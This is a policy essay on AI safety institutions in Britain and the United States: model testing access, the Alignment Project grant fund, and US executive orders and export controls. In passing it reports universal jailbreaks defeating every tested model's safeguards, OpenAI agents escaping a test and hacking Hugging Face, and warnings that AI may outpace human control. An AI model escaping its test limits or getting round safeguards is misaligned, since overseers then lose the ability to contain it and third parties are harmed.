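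Testing many models in the same way also reveals trends. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber-security tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. Its testers found universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, for every system they examined, but finding them took much longer than before on some models. Wikiwand's encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* quotes another finding from that month, that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before.

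DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) says that by May 2026 the institute's research showed models were rapidly getting better at complex cyber-attacks. In November, an attack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He added that November had brought more AI-assisted attacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

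Even under the name "Security", the AI Security Institute has kept studying some risks that are only loosely connected with weapons or crime, including risks in how people relate to AI. One project found that a chatbot's propaganda could be 50% more persuasive than a static message written by AI. Another found that nearly 10% of UK citizens used systems such as chatbots for emotional purposes every week. In June 2026 the institute released RealityTest, which tests whether an AI system admits to being an AI when a user asks, in text and speech and in five languages.

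The institute's most widely shared product may be Inspect, free software for testing AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. Inspect is close to the kind of public good that companies have little reason to pay for.

The tests can show that a model is able to produce instructions for an attack, but they can't show that it is unable to, because a more skilled attacker might succeed where the testers failed. In October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on gaps in how developers evaluate frontier models during training and testing (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

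### The loss of access in September 2026

No British law requires a developer to give the institute a model. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs warn that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that a company will give access before release, disclose incidents, or act if the institute considers a model more dangerous than the company does.

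Until September 2026 the arrangement had mostly worked. Then Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber-security and the life sciences, without giving it to the institute first. Jones reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. The company offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. In the same week, the institute could test only one of the two new models that mattered most for Britain's cyber defences, OpenAI's Astra, which OpenAI rated as having a "critical" level of cyber-security capability.

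The reason became clearer three weeks later, when Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber-security, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

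A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This is a coherent reason for a short delay, because a model that can find flaws in software could find them in American government networks. The official also justified the delay more broadly, saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. By that reasoning, partners would face a delay with every release, whatever the model could do.

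Anthropic appeared to comply with the request, although it was not an order. Stan notes that the US government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national earlier in the year. After that, Anthropic might reasonably have treated the request as a warning.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) noted that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, so it is unclear whether British diplomacy, pressure from the companies or something else led to the reversal.

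Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, but it was longer for individual models. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since early September, about five weeks before the reversal. Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models had been out for 19 days by the time of the reversal, so if the institute first received those three models afterward, it was too late to test them before deployment. The restored access covered future models, on the same voluntary terms as before.

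### Whether legal powers would help

Some MPs had begun to question the voluntary system before the White House request became public. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, sent the government a letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told another committee in a letter on 23 September that ministers were examining how existing institutions and rules needed to respond. He said they were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit the government to a law.

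A month later, in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Ros Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China but describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. In November the business committee listed the lack of statutory powers over access as one of ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety. It also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

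Parliament could give the institute a right of access by requiring developers to share each frontier model with it some weeks before releasing the model in Britain. How much this would achieve depends on why a developer withholds a model.

| Why the developer withholds the model | Voluntary access | Access required by law |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to release sooner or avoid criticism | The institute goes without | The developer must comply, or keep the model out of Britain |
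| Its own government asks it to wait | The developer will probably wait | The developer can cite British law as a reason to refuse |
| Its own government forbids sharing | The institute goes without | The institute still goes without, and British customers may lose the model too |

The September episode belongs in the second row. A legal duty might have given Anthropic a respectable reason to refuse the White House, but it would not have helped against a binding export ban, which the United States had used that summer. The business committee acknowledges that companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain's leverage comes from its market, and a developer that thought the market too small to be worth the trouble could release its models there late or not at all.

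Opponents of legal powers fear that such powers would end the companies' cooperation. The companies currently share more than their models with the institute, which says they also give it privileged access to their development approaches and let it support their safety decisions. A law can require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it can hardly make an engineer volunteer her worries about a safeguard. If the institute's findings could lead to a fine or a ban, company lawyers would want to approve what employees told it.

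Parliament could reduce this problem by giving enforcement to a separate regulator. British aviation already works this way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch looks for the causes of crashes, while the Civil Aviation Authority enforces safety rules. The institute could keep testing models and advising developers, and the regulator could punish a company that refused to hand over a model. The separation would reassure companies less if the regulator could demand all of the institute's notes.

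A narrow legal duty seems better than relying entirely on goodwill. The fear of losing companies' cooperation was more persuasive when that cooperation looked dependable, but the events of September showed that a third party can interrupt it. The law would set a minimum, and companies could still offer more, which they have reason to do because the institute finds flaws for them at public expense. The duty would not let the institute stop a dangerous release, however, and the committee lists the lack of that power as a separate gap.

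Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead suggest making the institute less dependent on early access. It could help private testing companies become trusted suppliers and research ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. This work would continue if access were interrupted again. But if the institute went without access to the newest models for long, it would gradually lose the knowledge that makes its advice valuable. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against spreading the technical staff too thinly, and say that becoming a research funder is one distraction to avoid. The institute already runs a grant programme, the Alignment Project.

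### What a place inside government gives and costs

On 29 November 2026, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a letter. They warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They believed, with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. Self (2026) reports in *Burnham* that they also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

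Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. He called for a G20 agreement during Britain's presidency in 2027, based on principles that include human control of AI and independent checks on developers. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Few charities could get a technical warning onto a prime minister's agenda in a day. The institute has been unusually close to the prime minister's office. Until the end of September, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

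Because the institute is inside government, its security-cleared officials can also compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks, which a developer could not lawfully do alone. Experience from GCHQ helps them do this, and an intelligence agency will share such knowledge more readily with colleagues in government than with an outside laboratory. The chance to see unreleased models and influence policy partly compensates recruits for the lower pay.

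The same closeness weakens the institute's independence. Burnham asked for the letter to be published, and it appeared on the government's website under the name of his office (AI Security Institute, 2026). He could have withheld it if he had found the warning inconvenient. Leung's two jobs created a related difficulty. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanks her for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages investment in data centres. Someone who advises a government on attracting AI companies may find it awkward to tell the public that those companies' products are unsafe. The announcement gives personal circumstances as her reason for stepping back.

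Recruiting from the companies also risks capture. Leung and the chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, both worked at OpenAI, and staff who hope to return to a frontier developer might hesitate to offend it. Britain can hardly avoid recruiting from these companies, because most people who know how to test frontier models learned there. It could require staff to wait before joining a company whose models they have tested, though this would make recruitment harder.

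In principle, Parliament holds the institute to account through ministers, but in practice this has been slow. In a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of a Commons committee complained that its request for a meeting with the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date during a recess, when the MPs were unavailable. An agency with its own statute might have a legal duty to report to Parliament, and a minister would need Parliament's consent to rewrite its mission.

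In the November letter, De Zoete and Burnikell warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. That evidence would appear first inside a frontier developer, where staff can use a powerful model to build its successor for months before anyone outside tests it. Pre-deployment access therefore comes too late to give ministers an early warning. For that, the institute would need regular information about how companies use their models internally, and at present it has no legal right to that either.

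## The Alignment Project, one fund with many contributors

The AI Security Institute's grant programme, the Alignment Project, is a pooled fund whose contributors include governments, philanthropists and several of the companies whose models need aligning.

### Where the £27 million comes from

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund's first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two British public research funders. In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three private funders joined them, which brought the total to £27 million.

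OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, or about 21%. The government's announcements do not break down the rest, but AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. If the total includes those credits, OpenAI and AWS supplied almost two-fifths of it, before counting Anthropic and Microsoft. The Government of Canada (2025) promised C$1 million, about 2% of the final total. The whole fund is about $36 million, roughly a tenth of what Anthropic may spend on safety compute in one quarter.

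Canada contributes through CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, which spends the money in Canada rather than paying it into a shared account. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists four projects, all led from universities in Toronto and Alberta, that receive C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year.

The Alignment Project also appears not to be a legal entity. Each funder signs its own agreements with the researchers it supports, and the terms can differ. The project is therefore a joint programme run by a government office, not a non-profit or a company. It was quick to set up because nobody had to found an organisation, appoint directors or negotiate a constitution.

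### From 800 applications to 60 projects

According to the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, the fund covers research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and on how to design systems that don't attempt them.

Researchers anywhere in the world could apply. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains that they first sent a short outline, with up to 500 words on the problem and up to 500 on what the project would deliver. The institute's own researchers judged the outlines on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their plans with a "research sponsor" from the institute. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions.

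The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. The winners come from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The best teams may work in those countries, but referees may also have trusted universities they already knew.

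Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to tell applicants a week later whether they had made the shortlist. Short outlines make such a quick review possible, but they also make it easy to misjudge ideas from unfamiliar fields, which the fund was trying to attract.

It did attract some. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives to study rules for AI systems already in use, including what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. In Alberta, Bei Jiang is adapting statistical tools to estimate how often very rare failures happen. If a model misbehaves once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the problem.

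LawZero also won a grant for its Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few aims of its own as possible.

It is too early to judge the fund by its findings. The default length of a project was one year, so many of those announced in February 2026 will still be running.

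The government said at the time that a second round would open that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expected to run other academic grant schemes. The paper gave no reason. The first round had used the full £27 million, so another would have needed new pledges. The £120 million that ministers promised the institute in October could pay for a second round, but they have not announced a plan to use it that way. A coalition can raise money quickly for a single round, but researchers can't plan their careers around a fund that may not reopen.

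### What grantees receive and what they owe

Grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million, and the average is about £450,000. Grantees can also receive cloud-computing credits, credits for using commercial AI models, and regular advice from an alignment researcher at the institute. This support doesn't include access to unreleased models, so a grantee who needs to study a model during training still has to persuade its developer to allow it.

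Companies can apply too. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), universities and non-profits receive grants, while a for-profit company may receive venture capital in exchange for shares. A private investor in the coalition can therefore come to own part of a company whose research the coalition supports.

Grantees own their results, but the standard contract from DSIT, the ministry that houses the institute, gives the government a permanent, free, worldwide licence to use them in support of other projects. The contract gives contributing companies no such licence, although the government can pass its licence on to them or to others.

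Researchers may not always be free to publish. The institute says it will decide any restrictions case by case, and that projects with venture capital may have commercial information to protect. Commercial secrecy would weaken the case for public funding. A simple remedy would be to require publication by default and let the institute make exceptions only for security reasons.

The ministry's contract also gives grantees little certainty. The ministry pays them monthly in arrears, reviews each grant every month, and can change the project or the amount of money with reasonable written notice. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, even if the other has done nothing wrong. A university can bear that risk more easily than a small non-profit, which might have to lay off its staff.

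### Whether contributing companies can influence selection

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence the existing selection process and only increases the number of projects the fund can support. This is credible for the first round, because OpenAI announced its contribution after experts had reviewed that round's applications.

But this statement comes from one contributor and does not bind the others. The institute tells applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", which would allow a company to favour research that suits it. Applicants also agree to let the institute's partners process the information they submit, which could show a frontier developer what outside researchers plan to do next.

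The other written safeguards are modest. Research sponsors may not sit on the panel that assesses proposals they helped write. The institute says it will consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but its guidance and answers to applicants do not explain what would disqualify a reviewer. The conflict-of-interest section in the ministry's contract imposes duties only on grantees. None of these documents bars a company from scoring a proposal that might embarrass it.

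Some people also have more than one role. The advisory board, which guides the fund's "direction and research focus" according to the AI Security Institute, includes Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, whom Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identifies as a member of OpenAI's board. Bengio is also an adviser, and LawZero is a grantee. The advisers do not make the awards, so these overlaps do not imply that any of them acted improperly. A published record of who withdrew from which discussions would settle whether anyone did.

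Separate budgets provide some protection against one contributor blocking research it dislikes. If a team wants to show that a technique OpenAI relies on doesn't work, and OpenAI declines to fund the work, another contributor still can. The risk would be greater if all £27 million were in one account and the largest contributors had seats on the board that spent it.

OpenAI could still hurt the fund by leaving. Its £5.6 million contribution pays for about 12 average-sized projects, and officials who hope for another may not want to offend the company. Governments could reduce this pressure by asking companies to commit their money several years in advance. They could also bar companies from scoring proposals. The fund would lose little by this if, as OpenAI says, the companies don't want to influence which projects are chosen.

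Companies may also shape the field without influencing decisions on individual proposals. OpenAI argues that frontier developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while outsiders should explore theory and unusual ideas. This division of labour is sensible as long as developers control the models, but it leaves the companies to study their own products. Outsiders could do more of that work if contributors gave grantees access to models as well as money.

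### Should the institute be a funder at all?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri oppose a funding role for the institute because they want its technical staff to work where it can add something unique. Many organisations can give out grants, but few can test whether a frontier model can attack a computer network. They suggest that the institute work with ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research and already contributes to the Alignment Project. The institute would help decide which research matters most.

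How strong this argument is depends on how much time the grants take. Nobody has published that figure, but the design of the first round allows a rough estimate:

| Task | Assumption | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 800 outlines | Half an hour each | 50 |
| Helping 101 shortlisted applicants | One day a week for four weeks | 404 |
| Supervising 60 projects for a year | Half a day a month | 360 |
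| Total | | 814 |

At 220 working days a year, that is the work of 3.7 full-time people, less than 4% of a technical staff of more than 100. But the work falls mainly on people who understand alignment, and if the institute has 15 of them, the grants take up a quarter of their time. That might be a poor use of their time when the institute is also trying to test several new models a month.

Expert judgement also makes the institute a good funder. A grants office with no alignment researchers would have to rely on outside referees, many of whom work for frontier developers or hope for grants themselves. The institute's staff know from their own tests which safeguards fail and which questions nobody is studying. The fund accepts proposals to look for new threats, and staff who understand national security can better judge whether the results would be safe to publish.

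The institute can also bring together contributors who might not otherwise cooperate. OpenAI said it chose the institute for its existing coalition, stock of reviewed proposals, experience of running grants and mandate focused on serious AI risks. That experience is short, but the AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes two earlier schemes, one of which supported 20 projects on AI risks to critical infrastructure and society.

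The Alignment Project also gives researchers another chance at funding if Coefficient Giving, the dominant philanthropic funder, dislikes their ideas. So does the frontier developers' own, much smaller fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that this fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees.

The institute's researchers should probably set the priorities and help judge proposals, while a research council handles contracts, payments and monthly reports. This split would address most of Cavanaugh and Camilleri's objection while keeping the expertise that attracted the other contributors.

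### One funder or three

The Alignment Project has many contributors and one selection process. A government could instead encourage the contributors to run separate funds. To compare the two, suppose a funder rejects a sound idea 30% of the time and accepts an unsound one 10% of the time.

If three funders each have a 30% chance of rejecting a sound idea and decide independently, the chance that all three reject it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But AI safety is a small field, and the funders might well consult the same referees. Suppose those referees determine all three decisions in half of cases, and the funders decide independently in the other half. The chance of three rejections is the average of 30% and 2.7%, or about 16%.

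| | Sound idea finds no funder | Unsound idea finds a funder |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 30% | 10% |
| Three independent funders | 2.7% | 27% |
| Three funders with shared referees in half of cases | 16% | 19% |

With three funders, a good idea that one rejects can still get money from another, but so can a bad one. In most sciences an unsound project does little harm beyond wasting some money, but in AI safety it could also produce a method that makes models more capable or easier to misuse. A single careful funder can stop such a project by refusing it, whereas three funders stop it only if they all refuse.

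The table also assumes that every funder can afford every project it likes. Three funders sharing £27 million can't support more research than one funder with the same sum. They would support a more varied set of projects, but funding an unusual idea that a single funder would have rejected would mean dropping a more conventional one. The variety is still worth having if nobody knows which approach to alignment will work.

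A single fund is better suited to large projects. A £12 million project fits within a £27 million budget but not within any of three separate £9 million budgets. The three funders could pay £4 million each, but then all of them would have to agree. If each independently had a 70% chance of approving a sound project, the chance that all three would approve it would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, compared with 70% at the single fund. Two funders could go ahead without the third, but each would have to spend two-thirds of its budget on the project.

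The Alignment Project has made little use of this advantage. It said it might consider grants above £1 million, but it divided its money among 60 projects, and three smaller funds could have done the same. Its main benefits so far have been a single application form, compute credits and advice from the institute.

The Alignment Project also doesn't give applicants several independent chances. Each contributor may apply its own criteria, but the published process provides for this only at the second stage. By then the institute's researchers had rejected about 700 of the 800 applicants, for whom the project was effectively a single funder. It could easily restore some variety by letting each contributor pick a few proposals from the rejected outlines, as long as contributing companies couldn't pick work on their own models.

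### What studies of science funding have found

In *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2020), Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen reviewed the debate over whether to give large sums to a few scientists or smaller sums to many. They screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely. Many of the empirical studies found that research performance stayed flat or rose less than proportionally as grants grew.

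This supports the decision to fund 60 projects instead of five. It may apply less well to research that needs a lot of compute, where half the money can buy an experiment too small to be informative. That would be a problem for an attempt to train a new kind of model, but it isn't for most of the fund's projects in mathematics or economics.

How a funder treats its grantees may matter as much as how many grantees it has. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two groups of American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute had appointed the 73 investigators in the first group in the mid-1990s. It supported them for at least five years, let them change direction and tolerated early failure. The 393 scientists in the second group had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly depended on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose grants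 were shorter and tied to specific projects.

After adjusting for differences in the two groups' earlier records, the study estimated that Howard Hughes support led scientists to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations. The Howard Hughes scientists also published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking risks. Support was not assigned at random, so the institute may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do well. It also gave them more money, which may explain some of the difference.

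The British ministry's terms are stricter than the NIH's. The ministry recommended that projects it funds directly last four to six months, and it reviews them monthly. Short contracts limit waste and suit a field that changes quickly. But monthly reviews also give researchers good reason to choose problems where they can show progress quickly. That could steer them away from the approaches the fund was meant to find, ones that might still work when current methods fail.

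The first study concerns the size of grants and the second concerns their length and conditions, so neither compares one funder with several. To test the arithmetic above directly, someone would need to send the same proposals to one funder and to three, then follow what became of the research. That would be expensive and take years.

A smaller experiment tested one of its assumptions, that referees are independent. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer, Filut and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications. Two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so reviewers might agree more about weak ones.

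If chance plays that large a part, a single fund could gain much of the benefit of three funds by dividing its money among separate panels and letting applicants try more than one. But separate panels wouldn't help an idea that nearly everyone in the field dislikes. That idea would need a funder with different tastes, its own referees and enough money to act alone.

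## The United States, where national security agencies shape testing and research

The American counterpart to the AI Security Institute has about an eighth of the institute's funding and no permanent director. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which frontier models qualify for early government testing. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two models off the market.

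### A small center in the Commerce Department

President Biden's administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit. It put the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The first testing agreements, in which OpenAI and Anthropic promised the institute access to their models, followed about ten months later, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

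In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on national security risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems. He also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, a task more related to trade than to safety. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

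Lutnick could do this without Congress because the center has no statute of its own. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the center a statute, as Roll Call reports in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure.

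If each employee costs $250,000, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Anthropic may spend $10 million on compute for safety research in two or three days.

The center nevertheless has good access to models. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and by then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weakened or removed safeguards so that testers can measure what a model can do, not just what it refuses to do. Experts from other agencies take part through a taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities, so the center can draw on weapons and intelligence expertise that it could not afford to hire.

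The center also does research with companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry and Scale supplied the capacity to build the test. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. The best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. The two organisations work under a type of research agreement that lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and facilities but not money, which suits the center because its funds are limited.

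Scale's announcement was also one of the few ways the public could learn about the center's work. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) said the center had reportedly been told to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. By November, the center had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

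Its leadership has been equally unsettled. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Bennet reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

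Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Britain's institute has benefited from similar closeness, but it also publishes much of its research, so outsiders can compare that research with what ministers say. If the center didn't publish its findings, nobody outside government could tell whether the White House had changed them.

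### Other federal money for safety research

Several other agencies fund work that overlaps with AI safety, usually under names such as "trustworthy AI", "robustness" or "assurance". These varied labels make it hard to calculate total spending reliably.

The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of university computer science, launched a programme on safe learning systems in 2023, worth about $20 million and partly funded by Open Philanthropy. That year the foundation and NIST also put $20 million into a university institute for trustworthy AI, led from Maryland. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has funded defences against inputs designed to fool AI systems. IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, has funded methods of finding hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

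These programmes give researchers several public funders with different priorities. But the military and intelligence agencies mainly want AI systems that they can rely on in their own work. An agency can fund excellent research on whether an enemy could fool a drone's camera but have little interest in whether a commercial model might resist being switched off.

The House committee that backed the center also voted 29–0 to make permanent a pilot scheme that gives academic researchers computing power and data. The scheme could be as useful as grants to safety researchers outside the companies, because they otherwise can't afford experiments on large models.

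### The executive order of June 2026

Trump was due to sign a broad order on AI and cyber-security on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June set the limit at 30 days.

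The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
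3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important systems before attackers exploit them.

The 30 days come before release to the partners, so the public may wait longer. Participation is voluntary, and under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

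Cyber-security officials designed the new process, so only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it could help someone design a biological virus or was good at deceiving its developers. The center can still test for such dangers under its own agreements, but in the new process the Commerce Department is only one of the bodies that the agencies in charge must consult.

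The order also provides no new money for research. It directs the White House budget office to find out whether existing grant programmes have funds to spare for AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities.

The order set a fast pace, giving officials 60 days to design the framework, and they reportedly finished by 1 August. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order laid the basis for a workable system but should have made participation mandatory. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that it relies on broad executive discretion and avoids the ordinary rulemaking process, in which an agency publishes a draft, answers comments and can be challenged in court. That process often takes more than a year, which is too slow for a technology whose leading models change every few months. But Congress could have let officials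 start with temporary rules and required them to consult the public afterwards.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the Commerce Department's order unprecedented and reported that the stated reason was national security.

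Export controls usually stop goods from leaving the country, but this directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, the company switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The decision followed a review of the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

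The episode showed that the US government can stop a frontier model within a day, which no other institution described so far can do. Britain's institute could only have asked the company to stop it. The power to act that quickly would be extremely valuable if a model were helping terrorists build a weapon.

The power is also poorly suited to safety. It depends on who uses a model, not on what the model does, so it wouldn't obviously cover a model escaping its developer's control in an American data centre with only American staff. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind these controls, exempts most decisions under it from the usual requirements for public rulemaking and judicial review, so a company that thinks the department has made a mistake has few ways to challenge it.

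OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. That may be literally true, but developers now know what the Commerce Department could do if they decline a voluntary request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

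An actual licensing law would probably give companies more protection, because it would have to specify which models need a licence, how long officials may take to decide and where a developer can appeal.

### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The government has not published the voluntary framework. In August 2026, Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for it. It sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on the organisation's behalf that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, who may release and use these models.

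The suit had produced 132 pages by mid-September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) thought they revealed very little. Protect Democracy then agreed to narrow its request. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with a letter of 30 October, in which officials withheld all 30 records they had found. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have a model early. The first message dates from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they had a finished framework. The remaining record, which officials cite for their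 legal authority, is a draft executive order from 24 May, before Trump signed the final version.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, but they don't apply equally to all of it.

| Information withheld | What secrecy can protect | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | Test methods and thresholds that a developer or foreign state could try to get around | Whether taking part is voluntary in practice |
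| Names of trusted partners | Companies' customer lists, and the partners themselves from attack | Whether officials favour their political friends |
| Legal basis | Confidential advice from government lawyers | Whether any law permits what officials are doing |
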